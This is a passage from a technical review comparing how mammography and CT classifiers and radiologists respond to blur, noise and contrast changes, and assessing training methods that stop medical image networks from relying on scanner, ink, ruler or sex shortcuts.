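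That result fits a network that relies on texture throughout the breast, or on scanner grain. But blurring outside the boxes also alters far more of the picture, since a mammogram has millions of pixels and three boxes cover fewer than 200,000. Blurring boxes of the same size at random places would have been a useful control, as would adding noise outside the boxes to replace the grain that the blur removed.

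The boxes may also have been too small. On a detector with 0.07 mm pixels, a 250-pixel box is 17.5 mm wide, so a 20 mm mass would extend beyond it, and the long lines of an architectural distortion might extend much further. Blurring outside the box would then blur part of the lesion's margin. Cancers that a radiologist missed had no box, so if the analysis included them, blurring outside the boxes meant blurring the whole image, which would make the two results more alike.

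### Borders and bright interiors

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) suggest in the preprint, though not in the journal version, that networks judge a soft tissue lesion mainly by its border and radiologists more by its bright interior. Blur softens the border but leaves the interior bright, so it would impair the networks' judgements but not the radiologists'. Training on blurred images would force a network to use the interior, as radiologists do. They also predict that networks relying on the border should do worse on women with dense breasts, because dense tissue often obscures it.

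If this is correct, it reverses the usual worry that physicians look at shape while machines look at contrast. The network would be using the outline, and the radiologist would be judging how bright the lesion is relative to its surroundings, rather than the contrast of the whole image.

The region experiment counts against the hypothesis, unless many lesions were larger than the boxes radiologists drew around them. A lesion's border is usually in or near its box, so blurring inside the boxes should have caused most of the drop in the networks' performance, but it caused little. The preprint also calls the fine detail that the networks use "spurious" because radiologists can do without it. Yet radiologists judge a mass partly by its margin, so a network that relied on the margin would be using a real sign that is vulnerable to blur, not a shortcut.

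In the journal version, Makino and colleagues suggest instead that the difference may arise because networks tend to use texture more than shape, and cite the experiment with cat shapes and elephant skin. Blur affects both texture and edges, so blurring the images cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A direct test would show radiologists and networks one set of images with only the lesion margins softened and another with only the lesion interiors dimmed.

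NYU's publicity went further than either version. Its summary, which the Association of American Universities reposted as *Radiologists, AI Systems Show Differences in Breast-Cancer Screenings*, states that radiologists "primarily relied on brightness and shape", but the study varied neither. The results imply only that the features radiologists used for soft tissue lesions largely survived the blur. Brightness and coarse shape survived it, but so did the lesion's size, its position and any difference between the left and right breasts.

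The two versions also differ on microcalcifications. The preprint concludes from the different shapes of the curves that networks and radiologists use different fine detail, and that the detail networks use could be spurious or a new sign of disease. The journal version describes the same curves but calls the question inconclusive. The journal version's conclusion is sounder, because radiologists and networks could use the same microcalcifications and still have different curves if one group stops detecting them at a lower level of blur.

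### Do radiologists ignore fine detail?

Experiments that tested only people, not networks, have had mixed results. In *How does image quality affect radiologists' perceived ability for image interpretation* (2021), Boita, van Engen and colleagues showed fifteen breast radiologists 45 mammograms, each in its original form (level 1) and at six increasing levels of degradation. The radiologists knew where any lesion was and chose the worst version they still considered acceptable.

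| Degradation | Median choice, calcifications | Median choice, soft tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 3.5 | 5 |
| Quantum noise (lower dose) | 3 | 4 |
| Correlated noise (from processing) | 3 | 3 |
| Lower contrast | 2 | 2 |
| Higher contrast | 1.5 | 2 |

The greater tolerance of blur for soft tissue agrees with the NYU results. The low tolerance of contrast changes doesn't establish that radiologists depend on brightness, because one step of contrast isn't comparable with one step of blur. The original images also had high contrast already, which left little room to raise it. Both findings are based on opinions about image quality, not counts of cancers found or missed.

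Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, studied the impression that a radiologist forms in half a second. They cite an earlier experiment of this kind in which removing fine detail reduced d′, a measure of discrimination, from 1.06 to 0.26, while removing coarse structure reduced it only to 0.96. If the ratings follow normal distributions with equal spread, these values correspond to AUCs of about 0.77, 0.57 and 0.75. Radiologists therefore seem to depend on fine detail in a quick glance.

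The conflict with the NYU study may be smaller than it looks, because "fine" can refer to different scales of detail. In Raat and Evans's own experiment, 34 radiologists viewed mammograms that were 10 degrees high in their field of vision, with filters that removed everything coarser than 0.5 to 2 cycles per degree. If the picture covers 240 mm of the detector, those limits correspond to patterns that repeat every 48 to 12 mm, so the filtered images still contained most of what an ordinary mass looks like. NYU's strongest blur, by contrast, mainly removed patterns finer than 4 mm. The NYU radiologists also had unlimited time and could zoom in.

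### Noise, dose and contrast for both kinds of reader

The NYU study changed only blur. One comparison that varied noise had the opposite result, with the network more robust than the radiologists. In *Robustness of Deep Learning Algorithm to Varying Imaging Conditions* (2021), Kim, Lee and colleagues used CT scans of a phantom with faint discs in a uniform background. They trained a network on 10,000 images made from a scan at a single dose (200 mAs, the product of the tube current and the exposure time), half of them with an artificial disc. They then tested the network and twelve radiologists on 640 images of a different phantom at four doses. This table gives the AUCs at the highest and lowest doses.

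| Disc | Reader | 200 mAs | 26 mAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mm | Network | 0.998 | 0.965 |
| 9 mm | Radiologists | 0.964 | 0.602 |
| 5 mm | Network | 0.956 | 0.658 |
| 5 mm | Radiologists | 0.661 | 0.541 |

For the larger disc, noise barely affected the network but reduced the radiologists almost to guessing. For the smaller disc, the network's performance fell more than the radiologists' did, but only because the radiologists were already doing little better than guessing without the noise. The team therefore left the smaller disc out of its statistical test of robustness.

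The task suited the network because a faint disc on a uniform background is a coarse structure, which a network can find by averaging over many pixels, like the hypothetical detector that compares large blocks. The network had also trained only on images of such discs, whereas the radiologists had a short tutorial. A real abdomen has vessels and folds that look like lesions, so the result doesn't show that a cancer detector would stay accurate at doses too low for a radiologist.

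Patients' own mammograms are a more realistic but less controlled test. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) analysed eleven models from a public competition and 28,278 screening exams, of which 324 were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. When the X-ray exposure was one standard deviation higher, the combined models' specificity was 4.5% lower, while radiologists' specificity did not change significantly. Stronger breast compression was associated with 1.3% lower specificity for radiologists and no significant change for the models.

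Noise probably doesn't explain the first finding, because more exposure normally makes an image less noisy. Machines give more exposure to thick or dense breasts, and such breasts may themselves cause false alarms. The analysis adjusted for several clinical factors, but adjustment is less reliable than comparing the same breast at two exposures.

The closest successor to the NYU design used 80 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and is described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists*. Verboom and colleagues simulated the same five kinds of degradation as Boita and colleagues, including noise and higher and lower contrast, and compared AI systems with expert breast radiologists. The AI systems' performance declined more as image quality fell. With only 40 cancers of all types, the study would have difficulty analysing microcalcifications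 and soft tissue lesions separately, and the NYU results suggest that the gap between AI and radiologists may differ between the two.

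## Training methods meant to prevent reliance on artefacts

Developers can also try to stop a classifier from learning an artefact. They can change the mix of training images, as Tsue and colleagues did when they balanced the cancers from two countries. Other methods alter the images themselves or penalise the network for using certain features. To judge any of these methods, researchers need test images in which the artefact no longer predicts the diagnosis, because a network that doesn't use the shortcut may score lower on ordinary test images.

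### Separating disease features from the shortcut

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, a February 2026 benchmark by Müller and Berens, compares five methods on three datasets.

| Images | Label to predict | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick strokes |
| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Patient's sex |
| Cross-sections of the retina | Drusen (deposits under the retina) | A software filter that imitates acquisition noise |

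The shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images but only 5% of the images in the hardest test set, so a network that used only the shortcut would have an AUC of 0.05 on that set.

The simplest method, rebalancing, repeats images with rare combinations of artefact and label until the artefact no longer predicts the label. If the artefact matches the label in 95% of images, each of the other images has to appear 19 times as often as a common one. Adversarial training adds a second classifier that predicts the artefact from the network's features, and trains the network to make those predictions fail.

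The other three methods split the features into a part z₁ that predicts the disease and a part z₂ that predicts the shortcut, and penalise any dependence between them:

total loss = classification loss + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

Here λ is the weight of the penalty and D is the measure of dependence. Distance correlation is high when images that lie far apart in z₁ also lie far apart in z₂. MINE trains an extra network to estimate how much information z₁ contains about z₂. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the distributions of z₁ and z₂.

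The table gives AUCs on the hardest test set. The last two columns show how often a simple classifier could identify the shortcut from the disease features; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | AUC, X-rays | AUC, retina | Shortcut identified, X-rays | Shortcut identified, retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 80% |
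| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 55% |
| MINE | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 53% |
| MMD | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 88% |
| MMD and rebalancing | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 96% |

Müller and Berens recommend either MINE or the combination of distance correlation and rebalancing. The combination trains much faster (3 minutes on the X-rays, against 52 for MINE). They conclude that it works better than rebalancing alone, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the retina scans. On the X-rays, the combination and rebalancing alone differ by 0.01, far less than the variation between training runs.

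On the retina scans, rebalancing raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.90, but the shortcut remained almost as easy to identify as before. Achara and colleagues got a similar result when they balanced the training data.

Adversarial training and distance correlation did poorly on the X-rays without rebalancing, probably because the penalty conflicts with the task. When sex and disease match in 95% of the training images, a network that detects the disease can also predict sex with 95% accuracy, so penalising features that reveal sex also penalises features that reveal the disease. MINE did well without rebalancing, so the conflict can be overcome.

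A more basic problem with MMD is that, in Müller and Berens's formula, it measures whether z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, which is different from whether they are independent. If z₂ were an exact copy of z₁, the penalty would be about zero. This may be a simpler explanation than the one Müller and Berens suspect, that MMD is sensitive to how the features are distributed. The retina results are consistent with it, since with MMD and rebalancing each part contained information about both the disease and the shortcut.

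The benefit also depended on how closely the shortcut matched the label. On the digits, no method helped much until the match exceeded 85%, and at 98% the best methods raised the AUC by 0.25 to 0.30. On the X-rays, several methods already helped when the match was 70–85%.

None of the datasets contains cancer images or artefacts from a real scanner. Every method needs a label for the shortcut. Müller and Berens also warn that a network may switch to another shortcut once training suppresses the first.

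### Unlearning ink, rulers and instruments

The adversarial approach has a longer history in skin imaging. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) tested two versions of it on melanoma classifiers. In both, a second classifier learns to recognise the artefact from the features. Gradient reversal then flips the sign of that classifier's training signal before it reaches the main network, so each update makes the artefact harder to recognise instead of easier. The other version uses a confusion loss:

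confusion loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln qₖ

where qₖ is the probability that the second classifier gives to artefact class k, out of n classes. With two classes, the loss is 0.69 when the classifier is undecided and 1.20 when it is 90% sure, so the main network gains by keeping it undecided.

To create a strong bias, the researchers removed benign lesions with surgical ink from the training data and duplicated the inked melanomas many times. They then tested on 130 lesions, each photographed with and without ink. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.990 without ink and 0.902 with it. Gradient reversal raised the AUC with ink to 0.957. In a similar experiment with rulers pasted into the images, a combination of the two versions raised the AUC from 0.831 to 0.958. The lesions were the same in each comparison, so this is good evidence that reliance on the ink and the rulers fell, though some remained,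 since the AUCs stayed below those for the plain photographs.

The results were less consistent when the researchers tried to remove traces of the camera. They trained five kinds of network and tested each on five sets of images. The confusion loss improved the AUC in 18 of the 25 comparisons, but lowered it on all five sets for one kind of network. Gradient reversal improved it in only 10. The researchers had no record of which camera took each image, so they used the image's original dimensions instead, which also reflect the clinic it came from. The training may therefore have suppressed differences between patients as well as between cameras.

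In *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Zhang applied gradient reversal to the features of large pretrained pathology networks. This made the hospital much harder to predict from those features, while disease classification held steady or improved.

### Scanning the same tissue on several machines

Scanning the same glass slide on several scanners can produce images of the same tissue that differ only because of the equipment. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), from the Korean company Lunit, found that large pretrained networks give different outputs for the same tissue on different scanners. It proposes ScanGen, a method that adds a contrastive loss when developers adapt such a network to a task.

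A contrastive loss rewards a network for giving matched images similar features and other images different ones. A common form is

loss = −ln [exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)]

where s₊ is the similarity between the features of two matched images, the sum covers the matched image and the unmatched ones, and τ sets how strict the comparison is. Suppose τ is 0.1, the matched image has a similarity of 0.8, and two unmatched ones have similarities of 0.7 and 0.2. The loss is 0.32. If the matched similarity rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.13. Without the unmatched images, the network could satisfy the loss by giving every image the same features.

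The Lunit team tested ScanGen on predicting mutations in the EGFR gene, which affect the choice of lung cancer treatment. ScanGen made the networks generalise better across scanners, and their predictions were at least as accurate as without it.

*SCORPION* (2025), also from Lunit, provides a dataset for measuring this kind of agreement, with 480 tissue samples each imaged on five scanners. Its training method combines random image changes with a consistency loss, which penalises a network when its outputs differ between versions of the same image. The method improved agreement between scanners without reducing accuracy on the task.

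Matched scans avoid the main weakness of the camera experiment, because both images show the same patient and the penalty can't remove differences between patients. But agreement between scanners doesn't make a prediction correct. A network that relies on the stain may make the same predictions on every scanner and still fail at a laboratory that stains its slides differently. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses matched images to address both stain and scanner bias.

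The approach is harder to use in radiology, where scanning a patient twice takes time and, for X-rays and CT, exposes them to more radiation. CT pairs like Soliman's, which differ only in the reconstruction filter, can partly substitute for repeat scans, but they don't capture the effect of a different detector.

### Random changes and masks

Each time an image is used in training, software can change its brightness, contrast or noise by a random amount and leave the diagnosis label unchanged. If the changes are large enough, differences between scanners no longer predict the label well. This method requires neither matched scans nor a record of which scanner produced each image.

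Suppose images from scanner A are on average 20 grey levels brighter than those from scanner B, and brightness within each scanner has a standard deviation of 5. Brightness alone identifies the scanner with an AUC of 0.998. Adding a random brightness shift to each image lowers the AUC only to 0.98 if the shift has a standard deviation of 5, but to 0.68 if the standard deviation is 30.

Noise added to hide differences between scanners has to vary in amount from image to image. If two scanners produce noise with standard deviations of 5 and 8, adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every image raises these to 11.2 and 12.8, which a network can still tell apart by averaging over many pixels. Even when the amount varies, noise added independently to each pixel may leave each scanner's grain recognisable, because real scanner noise is often correlated between neighbouring pixels.

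Masking removes everything outside the lesion, including dark corners and rulers. In *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021) trained networks on two skin-image collections, HAM and ISIC, with and without masks drawn by software, and tested the networks on 688 images. Masking raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 66.7% to 75.6% for the networks trained on HAM, and left it about the same for those trained on ISIC (78.3% without masks, 77.4% with them).

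Most of the gain came from images from a Portuguese hospital, nearly all of which had black corners. The unmasked HAM networks had a specificity of 30.9% on these images. Cropping away the corners raised it to 65.8% and barely changed sensitivity. However, masking lowered balanced accuracy on images from two German hospitals for both training collections.

The masks also seem to have introduced an artefact. When Maron and colleagues replaced the software's masks on the Portuguese images with a dermatologist's, the specificity of the ISIC networks fell from 82.4% to 63.2%. They suspect that the networks had adapted to the way the software draws borders. Masks also leave any noise, colour casts or hairs within the lesion.

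### Guiding the network's attention

Researchers can also leave the image intact and use masks to train the network to keep its heat map inside the relevant region. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with lung outlines in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, because their dataset had no lesion outlines. A second network learns to distinguish real lung masks from the classifier's heat maps, while the classifier learns to produce heat maps that the second network classifies as real masks. This is meant to reduce "framing sensitivity", or dependence on borders, text and other surroundings.

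For one network, DenseNet-121, the share of the heat map outside the lungs fell from 0.325 to 0.270. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, rose from 0.898 to 0.926. But the training rewarded heat maps that look like lung masks, so the smaller share outside the lungs mainly shows that the training worked as intended. The study describes a test that changes the surroundings but not the lungs, but it reports no results from that test, so it is unclear whether the predictions depend less on the surroundings.

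The F1 scores may also be too high. The team added altered copies of X-rays to the smaller diagnostic groups before splitting the images into training and test halves, so versions of one X-ray could appear in both. In the smallest group, viral pneumonia, 3,655 of the 5,000 images were copies.

The group's later study, *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026), adds a penalty for relying too much on one visual cue. Software shuffles 16 tiles to disrupt shape, blurs the lungs to weaken texture, or halves their brightness. If these changes lower the score for the correct diagnosis by Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃, and the average drop is m, the penalty is

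(Δ₁ − m)² + (Δ₂ − m)² + (Δ₃ − m)²

The penalty is 0 if the three alterations cause drops of 2, 2 and 2, but 6 if they cause drops of 3, 0 and 0. The method therefore pushes a network towards equal sensitivity to all three alterations, even if some cues are more useful for the diagnosis than others. It would penalise a cancer classifier that correctly relied mostly on an irregular margin. The balance also depends on the strength of each alteration, which is arbitrary.

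The F1 score of DenseNet-121 rose from 0.899 to 0.931, and the balance score from 0.698 to 0.749. The paper describes a high balance score both as better and as a sign that one cue dominates, but under its formula a higher score means more equal drops. Both studies used the same dataset and divided it the same way. Their published counts of correct and incorrect diagnoses for COVID-19 and lung opacity are also identical after the new training, which would be unlikely for networks trained by different methods.

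### Testing with the alterations used in training

The balance score is calculated using the same three alterations the network was trained on. A good score therefore shows that the network learned to handle those alterations, but it is weaker evidence of how the network uses shape, texture or brightness in an ordinary X-ray.

Likewise, a network trained with random pixel noise may learn to average it away and still recognise a scanner's coarser grain. Its scores would then hold steady in a test that adds pixel noise, even if it relied on that grain. A steady score would be somewhat better evidence against such reliance if the network had not been trained to ignore pixel noise.

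A failure remains informative. Young and colleagues' melanoma classifiers, for instance, still changed their diagnoses under the kinds of alteration used in their training. For a more demanding test, researchers can keep some kinds of alteration out of training, or use real scans of the same tissue from a machine that the network has never met. (Retraining on blurred mammograms had a different purpose, to measure lost information.)

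### When the scanner carries real information

The main objection to all methods that force a network to ignore the scanner is that the scanner may be linked to real differences between patients. A hospital may send its sickest patients to one scanner, or use another only for screening. A network that ignores the scanner then loses information about how likely a patient is to have the disease.

Suppose 10% of women scanned on a diagnostic machine have cancer, compared with 1% on a screening machine, and a certain finding multiplies the odds of cancer by four. A woman with that finding has a 31% chance of cancer if she was scanned on the diagnostic machine and a 4% chance if she was scanned on the screening machine. If equal numbers of women use each machine, a network that can't tell the machines apart would give every woman with the finding a 19% chance.

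Strict invariance can also harm detection. If 10% of the women scanned on one machine have cancer and 1% of those scanned on the other do, a perfect detector's output would differ between the machines and be penalised for it. Developers can avoid this by requiring invariance only among patients with the same diagnosis. But if the cancers on one machine are also larger, this still discourages the network from using size. Masks can harm detection too, because they hide real signs of risk in the surrounding skin along with the artefacts.

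Researchers can test whether training for invariance has removed useful information by comparing the AUC before and after that training, separately for each scanner. Within one scanner, knowing the machine can't help to rank the patients, so a lower AUC suggests that the training removed information about the disease. Researchers can also compare the scores of patients who have the same diagnosis but were scanned on different machines. A smaller gap after training suggests that the classifier relies less on the machine, although some gap may remain because of real differences in severity. Scans of the same tissue on both machines would separate the effect of the machine from that of severity.

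Calibration (whether predicted probabilities match actual rates) needs a separate check, because an AUC would not reveal that a prediction of 19% is too high for one group and too low for the other. Phuntsho and colleagues found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in only 10 of the 705 studies they reviewed. A hospital could also combine an invariant image score with the reason for referral after computing it, and update that step when its referral practice changes.

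Data from other sources help only if the link between scanner and diagnosis is different in those data. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell breast MRI slices with a tumour from slices without one. All the slices with tumours came from scanners with one magnetic field strength, and all the others came from scanners with a different one. Every patient had cancer, so field strength held no useful information about whether a particular slice contained a tumour.

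The two networks were 99% accurate on validation images with the same link, but only 52% and 55% accurate on test images without it. Ordinary training on fewer slices gave 77% and 79%. A developer who used the validation images to choose between training methods would have had no reason to change anything.
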